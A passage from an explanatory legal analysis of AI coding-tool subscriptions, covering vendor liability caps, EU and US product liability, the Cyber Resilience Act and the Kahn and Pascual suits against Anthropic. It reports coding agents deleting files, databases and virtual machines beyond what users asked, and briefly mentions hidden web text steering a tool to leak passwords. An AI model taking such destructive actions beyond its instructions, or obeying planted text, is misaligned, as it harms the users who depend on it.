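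| Cap on liability | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Refunds for poor service | None, unless the law requires them | None, unless the law requires them | None, unless the law requires them |
| Changes to the service | At any time, without notice or liability | Allowed, with 30 days' notice only for harmful changes to the terms | At any time, without notice or liability, even for paid features |
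| Credits for outages | None | None | None |
| Disputes | Courts in San Francisco | Arbitration or small claims court, no class actions | Courts in two Texas counties, no class actions |

Anthropic's clause on agents is the broadest. It makes users responsible for actions including "software manipulation", and Anthropic warns in it that actions may not "operate as you intended". In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,000 project files after the user had told it to change only a test copy. The terms would still make the user responsible for the deletion.

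The table's wording for OpenAI comes from the company's *Service terms* (2026), which also require users to set limits and review what the agent does. The clause does not name Codex, and the separate clause on Codex covers only other people's licenses. OpenAI could argue that Codex is a "related" feature, but a customer could reply that OpenAI would have named such a well-known product if it had meant to include it.

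Anysphere's clause applies only if the customer turns on automatic execution, and it lists data loss among the risks. This is easier to defend because the customer chose to turn the feature on. However, a more general clause makes users bear the risks of relying on any of Cursor's suggestions.

Cursor's terms have changed along with the product. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from an automated tracker of company policies, the terms moved disputes from arbitration to Texas courts on 14 August. In late November, Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that Cursor had become Grok Build. It is unclear whether Anysphere's terms still govern the renamed tool or SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) have replaced them. SpaceXSI also supplies its products "as is" and makes users responsible for the agent's actions. Its liability cap seems to be based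 on everything the customer has ever paid, and does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct.

Under its general terms in 2025, GitHub also supplied its services "as is", left users responsible for code that Copilot suggested, and could change or withdraw its services without notice. It gave no refunds for partial months. It set no dollar cap on its liability, but it excluded liability for lost profits and data. Only its enterprise customers had a contract with credits for downtime, worth up to 25% of the fee for the affected service.

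A customer who looks for similar credits from OpenAI may misread its contract, because in OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), "service credit" includes prepaid usage. Vendors can still compensate subscribers voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it reset all subscribers' limits in April 2026, but subscribers cannot demand it.

Anthropic's terms also include an indemnity, under which users agree to cover Anthropic's losses from claims over products they develop with its services. If a client sued Anthropic over a faulty program that a freelancer had written with Claude Code, Anthropic could try to recover its losses from the freelancer, and those losses could exceed the price of the subscription. OpenAI asks for a similar promise only from businesses and organizations, though a freelancer may well count as a business.

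### Better promises for businesses

Business customers get a written promise of quality that individuals do not. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". If an update materially reduces what the services can do, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to give notice and leave. The agreement caps OpenAI's liability at 12 months' payments, but the cap does not apply to claims of gross negligence or willful misconduct.

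In its *Master Services Agreement*, Anysphere similarly promises that Cursor will perform "substantially in accordance with the Documentation". The agreement allows only changes that do not materially harm the service, but the customer still bears the risk of automatic execution.

These warranties give the customer a claim if a documented command does not work, but probably not if the model writes bad code, because the documentation is unlikely to promise good code. Still, the business terms show that vendors can afford to promise a working product, so it is hard to see why a person who pays $100 a month should not get the same promise.

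### Different terms in Europe

The companies concede more to customers where the law restricts their terms more tightly. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, OpenAI promises "reasonable skill and care" and preserves consumers' statutory rights. It also allows customers to use their local courts and sets no dollar cap on its liability to private users.

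But an addendum for commercial use restores the American cap and California law and courts. A freelancer in Berlin could therefore have much less protection under the contract than a hobbyist on the same plan.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024), a European version since replaced, banned commercial use, so a freelancer who used a consumer plan for paid work would have breached the contract before any fault occurred. The terms acknowledged the customer's right to satisfactory quality, but excluded lost profits and limited most other claims to six months' fees or €100. SpaceXSI's terms for European consumers also preserve their statutory rights, but require them to bring disputes in Ireland as far as the law allows.

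### Two lost days on a $100 plan

Suppose an American freelancer charges $100 an hour and has paid $100 a month for a coding tool for a year. They then lose two eight-hour days of billable work because of a fault in the tool.

Lost income: 2 × 8 × $100 = $1,600

Cap under Anthropic's or Cursor's terms: 6 × $100 = $600

Cap under OpenAI's terms: 12 × $100 = $1,200

Even the higher cap leaves the freelancer $400 short. Someone in the first month of a subscription would face a $100 cap with any of these vendors.

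A cap is the most a customer can recover, and this freelancer would probably recover much less. OpenAI and Anysphere exclude lost profits, and a court would probably classify the unbilled hours as lost profits. Anthropic excludes direct damages as well, to the fullest extent the law allows, so its cap matters only if a court rejects that exclusion.

The price of the two lost days is easier to claim in principle, but it is only $6.67 ($100 × 2 ÷ 30), and the consumer terms do not promise to refund it. A credit at the 25% rate that GitHub's enterprise customers could receive would be $25, less than 2% of the loss.

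### Why vendors limit their liability

Anthropic and Anysphere both state that they "would not offer" their services on these terms without the limits. They have a reasonable argument, because a coding tool can work on almost anything and the vendor does not know whether a customer is using it for a game or a company's payroll. The same mistake could cost one customer nothing and another a million dollars, even though both pay the same subscription.

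Compensating customers for even modest losses could use up the subscription price. At the rate in Tang and colleagues' logs, a programmer with five sessions each working day would suffer damage that is hard to reverse about once every 18 months. If each incident cost $1,600, as the freelancer's two days did, full compensation would average about $90 per customer per month, nearly the whole price of a $100 plan. The estimate is rough, but it shows why a vendor would have to charge more or restrict what its tool can do. Customers with little at stake would also pay for the losses of customers with a lot at stake, even though those customers know best what their data is worth and can back it up.

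The usual reply is that individual buyers cannot bargain over the terms. Switching vendors doesn't help much, since they all disclaim warranties of quality and their liability caps differ by only a few hundred dollars.

This could help a customer argue that the terms are unconscionable, because courts consider how the parties made the contract as well as how harsh it is. American courts have sometimes refused to enforce one-sided disclaimers for physical goods, but they have been less sympathetic to businesses that lose money through software. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a bug led a construction company to bid $1.95 million too low. Washington's Supreme Court enforced a license that limited recovery to the price of the software, even though other customers had already encountered the same bug. A freelancer who lost $1,600 would probably do no better.

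The vendors' argument justifies limits on liability for lost income better than it justifies refusing refunds. A refund can never exceed what the customer paid, so it does not expose the vendor to unlimited losses. Vendors could also let customers buy a higher cap, as couriers charge extra to insure a valuable parcel. A freelancer with a large project could decide whether the protection was worth the price, but none of these consumer contracts offers that choice.

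## Liability for damage caused by faulty software

Strict liability is separate from the quality rights and contract terms that govern refunds. It requires a manufacturer to pay for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful and even if the victim never bought anything from it. If a defective toaster sets a kitchen on fire, the owner can claim for the kitchen, and an injured guest can claim for the injury, without showing that the manufacturer made a mistake. Strict liability does not cover a toaster that only stops working, so the owner would have to rely on quality rights.

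Most faults in AI coding tools, such as a flickering screen or a month of poor answers, disappoint the user but damage nothing else. A fault that deletes the user's files is more like a toaster that starts a fire, because it damages something other than the product itself.

### A European law that starts on 9 December

The European Union has had strict product liability since 1985, but lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, settles the question by listing software among the products it covers (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than the original wording implied.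 The 1985 rules still govern older products.

It is unclear how this applies to a tool that first went on sale in 2025 and changes every few days. A "substantial modification" creates a new product, but an ordinary update does not. Unless other safety rules define the term, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also increase the risk or change its nature. A new model that can work unattended for hours might qualify, but a corrected menu would not. A vendor could argue that its tool is still a 2025 product, though that argument becomes less convincing with every major release.

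Each member state must write the Directive into national law by 9 December. The table shows their progress as of August, according to Reed Smith.

| Stage in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
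| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability since 1989. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October, but on 4 December Januschewsky still found no government bill there. At least four states have therefore adopted the new rules, and some of the others will probably be late. Northern Ireland must also adopt them, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

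Delay matters because a directive does not by itself give a private person a claim against a company. If a country misses the deadline, victims there will have to rely on existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the wording of the national law allows.

### Where the product ends and a service begins

The Directive covers software however the customer receives it, including "through a software-as-a-service model", but it does not cover services as such. A vendor might therefore argue, as it could under warranty law, that a coding subscription is a service.

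The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes a way to draw the line. The institute, an independent body of legal experts, compares a car with a taxi. Someone who buys a car uses a product, while a taxi passenger receives a service, even if the vehicles are identical. The difference is who uses the vehicle under their own authority. For software, the institute suggests four criteria:

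- who chooses this software for the task instead of some other means
- who decides when and how often it runs
- who supplies the prompts, commands or other input
- who primarily checks the output.

When a programmer types "fix the failing test", the programmer is directing the tool, so the tool is a product. The institute reaches the same conclusion about chatbots that turn a consumer's input into a requested output. An agent that runs every night, writes its own commands and passes its work to another agent for checking is a harder case. But it is still closer to a product than a service, because the programmer chose it and set the schedule, and nobody at the vendor steers it. If a freelancer uses the tool to build a website, the client receives a service from the freelancer, but the tool is still the vendor's product.

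The institute calls this view tentative, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. A customer would have another argument if the court classified the model as a service. The Directive treats a digital service as a component of a product if the manufacturer controls the service and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. A harness can do very little without a model. The institute considers a similar argument for apps, but warns that the court may find it far-fetched if the app did not really cause the harm.

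This rule on components helps Cursor's customers because the model they use in Cursor may come from another company. If a defect in the model made Cursor unsafe, customers could claim the full loss from either company, and the two companies would have to divide the cost.

The Directive also excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software". The institute distinguishes information that a system displays from information that it generates. In its example, a social media site shows a user's recipe for a skin remedy, and a typing error leads a reader to leave the remedy on for eight hours instead of eight minutes. The site is not liable for displaying the recipe, but it would be if its AI had written it. By the same reasoning, a vendor would probably not be liable when its coding tool quotes a dangerous command from somebody else's manual, but could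 be when the tool composes one.

### How safe a coding tool has to be

A product is defective under the Directive if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that the law requires. This differs from the quality test, since a useless product can be safe. Flicker is not a defect in this sense, and a weekly freeze is not one either unless it does something like corrupt a file by interrupting the tool during a save.

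Courts have to consider how the maker presents the product and how people will foreseeably use it, including misuse that is not unreasonable. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a vendor could not avoid liability just by stating in its terms that an agent may delete files. The vendor would also struggle to call the use of full-access mode an unforeseeable misuse, since it built the mode. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for behavior that causes harm.

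Even with these rules, it is hard to define a defect in a product that works partly by chance. When a glass bottle explodes, that bottle had a flaw that the others on the shelf did not. A language model is the same for every customer, so there is no faulty copy to compare with sound ones. The same model may carry out a request correctly a thousand times and then delete the wrong folder.

A court could look only at the event and decide that a tool must never empty a home folder when someone asks for a cleanup. This test is simple, and the European Law Institute notes that the definition of a defect does not require anyone to examine the code. But the institute also points out that software errors are largely unavoidable and that the public can't expect absolute safety. A court could instead ask whether the risk was higher than it should have been. This seems fairer to the makers, but it requires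 failure rates that usually only they have.

One way to judge a risk is to compare it with the cost of reducing it, although the institute says it is still in dispute whether the Directive permits this. Suppose that an agent wrongly destroys data once in 1,900 sessions, about the rate of hard-to-reverse damage in Tang and colleagues' logs, and that each loss costs €1,600. The maker could make the tool ask for confirmation before it deletes anything. Suppose this happens once in 20 sessions, takes the user ten seconds and prevents 80% of the losses. Over 1,900 sessions:

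Time spent confirming: 1,900 ÷ 20 × 10 seconds ≈ 16 minutes

Loss prevented: 0.8 × €1,600 = €1,280

At €100 an hour, 16 minutes cost about €26. Even if users became so used to the confirmation question that it prevented only 10% of losses, it would still save €160. By this test, a tool without the confirmation would be defective even if it destroyed nothing in 99.95% of sessions. A mistake that no cheap check could catch might not be a defect.

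Under the Directive, once a claimant has proved a product defective, a court may treat other products from the same production series as defective too. All users of one version of a model have, in effect, products from the same series. If one user proved that the version had a dangerous tendency to delete folders, the others could rely on that finding, though each would still have to show that the tendency caused their own loss.

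A maker's improvements to a product do not prove that the earlier version was defective. A claimant could not win merely by pointing to the stronger deletion checks that OpenAI later added to Codex.

### Updates and undiscoverable faults

A toaster maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the toaster left the factory. Software makers lose most of this defense because they remain liable for defects that come from software, updates or connected services within their control, and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. A maker has control for as long as it can send updates.

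If a version of Claude Code released in 2028 deleted files, Anthropic could not argue that the tool was safe when the customer subscribed in 2027. A customer who refuses an update that would have prevented the damage may receive less compensation or none.

A maker can also defend itself by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. It is not enough that the company itself didn't know about the defect. OpenAI would have struggled to use this defense for the deletions of July 2026, because the model had already deleted the wrong virtual machines in the company's own tests. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the published national bills keep the defense, but Finland's does not.

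### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is difficult when the vendor holds the server logs and safety test results. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make a claim plausible, the court must therefore order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. The vendor can also request evidence from the claimant, such as the session files on their computer.

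According to the Directive's preamble, companies should compile new documents from their records if necessary. For example, a vendor might have to count how often its agent had deleted files outside the project folder. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's bill expressly allows courts to order this, while Finland's limits them to evidence that already exists, so a claim could be easier to prove in Denmark than in Finland.

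The court must also presume some facts in the claimant's favor, unless the company disproves them.

| What the claimant can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
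| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

An agent that empties a home folder during a cleanup has obviously malfunctioned. The malfunction is less obvious when a database change slowly corrupts records, so the claimant would probably need the last presumption. The preamble mentions machine learning as a reason proof may be too difficult, and claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to rely on this presumption.

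No contract can exclude or limit this liability, so the caps in the vendors' American terms would have no effect on such a claim. According to Januschewsky, the new rules also mean that victims of property damage no longer have to bear €500 of the loss themselves.

A court may reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault, and a vendor would probably cite the victim's use of full-access mode or failure to keep a backup. A third party's mistake does not reduce the compensation, so the maker of an agent owes no less if a host's weak safeguards make a deletion worse, as Railway's did for PocketOS.

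### Which of the known losses would count

These rules are generous to victims, but they cover only a few kinds of damage. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work. They can also claim for destroyed or corrupted data, but only if they did not use it for professional purposes.

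A person can claim compensation if a defective product destroys a laptop they use for both work and games, but not if it destroys a file they use for both. The lawmakers' stated reason for excluding such files was the risk of too many lawsuits.

The deletions that made the news all happened before the new law applied, and most happened outside Europe. The next table shows what would probably happen if the same losses occurred in Germany in 2027.

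| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lemkin's database on Replit | No | Business data, which he recovered |
| PocketOS's database | No | The victim was a company |
| Lemos's production database | Probably not | Probably professional data, and he had a recent backup |
| Shumer's files | In part | Only files without any professional use |
| 48,000 project files | Only if the project was a hobby | Professional data do not count |
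| Baude's lecture notes | No | Professional data, which he recovered |

The Directive covers the cost of recovering data, but someone who can restore it for free has no material loss. Suppose an agent wipes a disk with 20,000 family photos and 3,000 client files, and a specialist charges €900 to restore it. The Directive covers only the photos, but restoring them alone might have cost the same €900. It leaves the calculation to national law, so one court might award the whole sum and another only part.

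If the photos are gone for good, the victim may receive very little, because family photos have hardly any market value. Compensation for the distress is available only where national law allows it.

The Directive also excludes pure economic loss, which is lost money or time without injury or damage to property or data. It does not cover a freelancer's two lost days or a usage allowance that a bug used up. It therefore does not cover the typical failure of a coding tool, which either only wastes time or destroys data used for work.

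The claims most likely to succeed would involve private life or physical things. The European Law Institute gives the example of an AI that writes firmware (the software inside a device) that then damages the device. If a hobbyist installed such firmware on a home heating controller and the controller burned out, the claim would concern ordinary property. The vendor might reply that the hobbyist should have tested the code first.

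### Programmers as manufacturers

The new law may affect programmers more as sellers than as victims. Anyone who develops software and supplies it commercially is a manufacturer, including a one-person business. Januschewsky builds his own tools with Claude Code and plans to let other people test one of his apps in mid-December. If such an app destroyed a customer's private files, its developer would be liable even if Claude had written the faulty code and the developer had checked it carefully.

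The developer would have trouble recovering the compensation it paid from Anthropic. The Directive lets a company that has paid a victim seek repayment from others liable for the same damage, such as the maker of a defective component. A coding tool helps to write the app but is not a component of it, so the developer would probably have only a contract claim, subject to the vendor's disclaimers. However, a vendor's model may well count as a component if the app calls it while running.

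Programs that people write only for themselves at home do not create this risk, and neither does free, open-source software developed and supplied outside any business. Januschewsky doubts that a free program on a company's website would qualify for this exemption.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which it withdrew in 2025. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. Reviving the 2022 proposal would not by itself help someone who lost work because, as the European Law Institute notes, it harmonized only disclosure and the burden of proof.

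### American law and the meaning of a malfunction

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Most states have adopted strict liability as described in section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. The third version, from 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property", but extends the rules to other things if people buy and use them in a sufficiently similar way. The European Law Institute observes that courts no longer rule out treating software as a product.

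In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, the judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in its conversations. The ruling was preliminary and did not find the app defective, and the parties later agreed to settle. It is still useful to someone suing the maker of a coding tool, because missing safeguards against deletion are a matter of design. But Garcia's claim concerned a death, the kind of harm for which strict liability exists.

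American law, unlike European law, also distinguishes between kinds of defect. A design defect affects every unit, while a manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a missing bolt. The third *Restatement* applies the idea of a departure from the intended design to malfunctions in general. This usually works for physical products. An airbag, for example, is meant to inflate when its sensors detect a certain impact. If it inflates exactly as specified and the passenger is still hurt, it did not malfunction, though its design may have been poor.

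Defining a malfunction as a departure from what the developer intended fits AI badly, because developers often specify the result a safety measure should achieve, not how to achieve it. If a coding tool's instructions include "never delete the user's files", every wrongful deletion would count as a malfunction and lead to strict liability, however carefully the company had built the tool and however rare the mistake was. The same deletion by a rival's tool without that instruction would not count as a malfunction. Companies would therefore have a reason to write fewer safety rules.

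One proposed solution is to return to the consumer expectations test in section 402A and judge the tool by whether it behaved more dangerously than its users expected. This removes the penalty for writing a safety rule and allows for some mistakes, since nobody expects an agent to be perfect. But expectations depend partly on warnings, and users could hardly say they expected better if a vendor had warned often enough that its agent might delete anything. The European rule avoids this problem because it is based on what the public is entitled to expect. It seems the better test for a product whose makers already publish such broad warnings.

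### The economic loss rule

Even if defects were clearly defined, the economic loss rule would still limit most American customers. Under this rule, a buyer generally cannot use product liability or negligence to recover money lost because a product failed, unless the product also injured someone or damaged other property.

The leading case is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), in which faulty turbines damaged only themselves. The companies operating the ships claimed repair costs and lost income. The Supreme Court rejected the claims, reasoning that a product's failure to work as promised is a matter for warranty law, where buyers and sellers can bargain over who bears the risk. The case concerned maritime law, but most states have a similar rule.

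The reasoning suits a shipping company better than an individual subscriber, who cannot negotiate terms. Courts still tend to decide claims about wasted time, lost income and poor answers under the contract and its disclaimers.

Deleted files could be an exception, because they are separate from the tool and a customer could argue that they are "other property". A vendor would reply that data are not property, or that losing them is only a commercial loss. American law has no general rule that answers this as plainly as the European Directive does. But American law also does not automatically exclude business property, so a company in PocketOS's position might have a better chance with a product liability claim in an American court than in a German one.

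The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill introduced on 29 September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm also seems broad enough to include financial injury, which would matter more to programmers than the classification as a product. The European Law Institute still listed the bill as pending in June 2026. The American Law Institute is working on principles of civil liability for AI that also address the distinction between products and services, though these would guide courts without binding them.

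### Security rules that do not reach flicker

Liability law applies after damage has occurred. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead sets requirements that makers must meet in advance, but only for security. It applies to products with digital elements, including apps and computer programs, so it clearly covers the part of a coding tool that runs on the customer's computer.

Since 11 September 2026, EU rules have required makers of digital products to report serious security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability or within a month for an incident.

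The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to design their products with security in mind, release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates for a stated support period.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. If hidden text on a web page could make a coding tool send the user's passwords to a stranger, the vendor would have to repair the weakness, and report it if attackers were already using it. An attacker can't use flicker, so the Act does not require anyone to fix it, however many people it annoys. A freeze counts as a vulnerability only if someone can cause it deliberately or use it to get past a protection. A deletion that results purely from the model's mistake is harder to classify, because it can do as much damage as an attack but involves no attacker.

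The Act can also help with a claim for damages. Under the Product Liability Directive, a breach of mandatory security rules counts as evidence of a defect, and the court must presume the defect if the rules were meant to prevent the damage that occurred. A hobbyist would therefore have an unusually strong case if an attacker erased their photos through a weakness that the vendor had illegally left open.

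## Lawsuits and regulators over AI subscriptions

Strict liability does not cover a subscriber who paid full price for a month of poor service and lost nothing else. Two lawsuits against Anthropic in a federal court in San Francisco seek refunds on other legal grounds. Both are proposed class actions, in which one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Such suits make it practical to sue over sums that hardly anyone would pursue alone.

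### Full price for a degraded service

In *Pascual v. Anthropic*, Isabelo Pascual alleges that Anthropic kept charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers full price while giving them less than they had paid for. The suit covers people who bought directly from Anthropic between 4 March and 6 May 2026, according to *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (6 August 2026) in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks.

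Pascual relies partly on the quality faults that Anthropic acknowledged in April. He also objects to a rule of 26 March that made the five-hour usage limits run out faster during weekday peak hours. Anthropic dropped the rule on 6 May and raised the limits. It had already reset subscribers' allowances in April, but Pascual alleges that nobody got a refund for the earlier weeks.

Anthropic's own report is good evidence that the faults existed. Showing who lost what is harder, because the changes affected different people. The table combines the peak-hour rule with the changes in that report.

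| Change | Dates in 2026 | Who was most likely to lose by it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | People who left the setting alone or could not change it |
| Faster use of five-hour limits | 26 March to 6 May | People who worked at peak hours on weekdays |
| Repeated deletion of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | People who returned to idle sessions |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Anyone using the affected models |

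A hobbyist who programmed only at weekends, chose high effort and always started a new session would have encountered any of these changes on only one of the nine weekends in the period, that of 18 April. Anthropic measured the effect of that weekend's change at 3% in a single test. A professional who left sessions open over lunch every weekday could have been affected by all four changes.

Paying every subscriber the average loss would undercompensate those affected by the defects and pay others who lost nothing. Suppose 1,000 people each paid $210 for the nine weeks on a $100 plan, and 300 of them lost a fifth of the value while the rest lost nothing. The total loss is 300 × $42, or $12,600. An equal split would give each person $12.60, less than a third of what each of the 300 lost. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that class members who suffered no concrete harm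 cannot recover damages in federal court. Pascual would therefore need a way to identify the people affected, and Anthropic's server logs are probably the only complete source.

He would also need to show that Anthropic broke a promise or made a statement that misled buyers. The company's terms let it change the service at any time without notice, which makes a breach of contract claim difficult. A false advertising claim avoids that problem, but it has to be based on something Anthropic told people before they paid.

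### Five and twenty times more usage

*Kahn v. Anthropic* concerns the advertising of Anthropic's two Max plans. Anthropic sold them with the words "5x or 20x more usage than Pro" and offered the larger one at a 50% saving. *Class Action Complaint* (Kahn, 2026) alleges that subscribers received much less. Karl Kahn, of Washington, D.C., subscribed to Pro in June 2025, moved to Max 5x in January 2026 and Max 20x in April, and sued on 14 June. According to ChannelNews' *Anthropic Faces Class Action Over Claude Max Usage Limits*, an expanded complaint followed on 8 September, and a second subscriber, Solomon Smith, is now also a plaintiff.

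The dispute arises because Claude has two usage limits, one for each five-hour session and one for each week. Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* explains that the advertised multiples apply only to the session limit. Anthropic launched Max in April 2025 without a weekly limit and added one that August.

Kahn's main evidence comes from emails that he says Anthropic sent on or around 28 July 2025. Each email gave the hours of use per week that subscribers could expect on their own plan only, so they could not compare plans. Kahn put the figures side by side. The table gives them for the model Sonnet 4, with the price per hour calculated at 4.3 weeks to the month.

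| Plan | Monthly price | Advertised multiple | Hours per week | Weekly multiple | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1 | 40–80 | 1 | 6–12 cents |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5 | 140–280 | 3.5 | 8–17 cents |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20 | 240–480 | 6 | 10–19 cents |

The hours can exceed the 168 in a week because people run several copies of Claude Code at once.

These figures also undermine the advertised saving. If Max 20x provided 20 times the usage of Pro, each Pro-sized allowance would cost $10, half the $20 it would cost on Max 5x. At the weekly multiples, it costs about $33 on Max 20x and $29 on Max 5x, which makes Max 20x the most expensive of the three plans per unit of usage and Pro the cheapest.

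The emails are limited evidence. They gave estimated ranges for "most" users of two older models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, with no Opus figure for the Pro plan, and Anthropic has changed its limits since. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's head of growth as saying that usage patterns had "changed fundamentally" since the company designed its plans. Still, Anthropic provided the ranges itself and would have to explain why they should not count.

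### Fifteen percent of a week in five hours

Kahn also alleges that one five-hour session on Max 20x, used "to the fullest extent permitted", could consume 15% of his weekly allowance. At that rate, the allowance would run out after about 6.7 full sessions, while a week has time for more than 33.

This figure does not by itself show that the advertising was misleading. If a full session on Pro also used 15% of Pro's weekly allowance, both limits would be 20 times higher on Max 20x, and the claim would be true by any measure. What matters is the ratio between the two multiples:

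share of the week used by one full Max 20x session ÷ share used by one full Pro session = session multiple ÷ weekly multiple

If Max's session limit is 20 times Pro's, and its weekly limit is 6 times Pro's by Kahn's estimate, the ratio of the two multiples is about 3.3. A full Pro session would then use 4.5% of the weekly allowance, which would last for about 22 full sessions. A Max subscriber would get six times as much work done in a week but reach the weekly limit after far fewer full sessions. This calculation only illustrates the argument, because it combines a percentage from 2026 with estimates from 2025. Anthropic could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the actual limits.

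The same arithmetic helps Anthropic with some customers. A Max 20x subscriber who uses five full sessions a week uses 75% of the weekly allowance and never reaches the limit. In those sessions they get 20 times what a Pro subscriber would get, as advertised. Only people who want more than six or seven full sessions a week get a smaller multiple.

### The ruling of 6 November

Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its terms clearly referred to extra usage per session and that Kahn could read them otherwise only through "impermissible leaps", according to *Anthropic* (Mealey's, 2026). After the complaint was expanded, the company responded again on 22 September. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports that the company called the suit a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception."

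Kahn and Smith sued under three California statutes. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act bans specific deceptive practices, such as claiming that a service has benefits or quantities it does not have. The False Advertising Law covers statements that the seller knew, or with reasonable care should have known, were untrue or misleading. The Unfair Competition Law bans any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Both men also claim negligent misrepresentation, breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Kahn lives outside California but argues that he can use its law because Anthropic chose it in its own terms.

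Magistrate Judge Alex Tse allowed the case to continue but dismissed some claims, with permission to amend them. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss* (2026), he applied the "reasonable consumer" test, which depends on whether a significant portion of the targeted consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and can dismiss the claim only if the advertisement itself makes deception impossible to prove, which rarely happens.

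Subscribers pay by the month, so Tse found it plausible that they would read "20x more usage" as usage per month. Anthropic replied that it disclosed the weekly limits and that an asterisk after "more usage" led to a qualifying statement. This defense did not end the case, but it may still persuade a jury, particularly if Anthropic can show that most buyers understood what a session was. The plaintiffs will probably need stronger evidence than angry Reddit posts, perhaps a survey of people who saw the sales page.

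Anthropic also argued that a Claude subscription is neither a good nor a service under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, but Tse rejected this. Kahn had pleaded that the plans were services or, alternatively, tangible goods because they physically change computer hardware. On this point, the Act is easier for subscribers than warranty law, where classifying a plan as a service can remove the promise of quality altogether.

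Anthropic did better on whether the Act covered Kahn. The Act protects only people who buy for personal, family or household purposes, and Tse found that Smith had given enough detail to show this but Kahn had not. Kahn stated that his use was personal, but he also described needing more usage "to manage his projects" and to complete his work. Many heavy users of coding tools would face the same difficulty, since people who program for a living are the most likely to reach a weekly limit.

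### Qualifiers in advertisements

A case about deliveries shows that courts can draw fine distinctions within this kind of advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and several states sued Uber over its Uber One subscription. *FTC mostly succeeds in avoiding dismissal of claims against Uber; states must* (Tushnet, 2026) describes how the court treated two of the company's promises.

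Uber told customers that they would save $25, without mentioning that it hadn't subtracted the subscription fee. The court let the FTC pursue its claim over that statement because reasonable consumers might assume that Uber had already subtracted the fee. But it rejected the FTC's claim about "$0 delivery fees" on eligible orders, because customers could tell from the word "eligible" that conditions applied, even if they had some trouble working out which orders qualified.

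Anthropic's advertising falls somewhere between the two. The asterisk on "20x more usage than Pro" gives some warning, but the claim sounds complete without it, whereas "eligible" raises an obvious question. The 50% saving looks more like Uber's $25, because buyers have no reason to suspect that a saving on usage disappears when they count usage by the week instead of the session.

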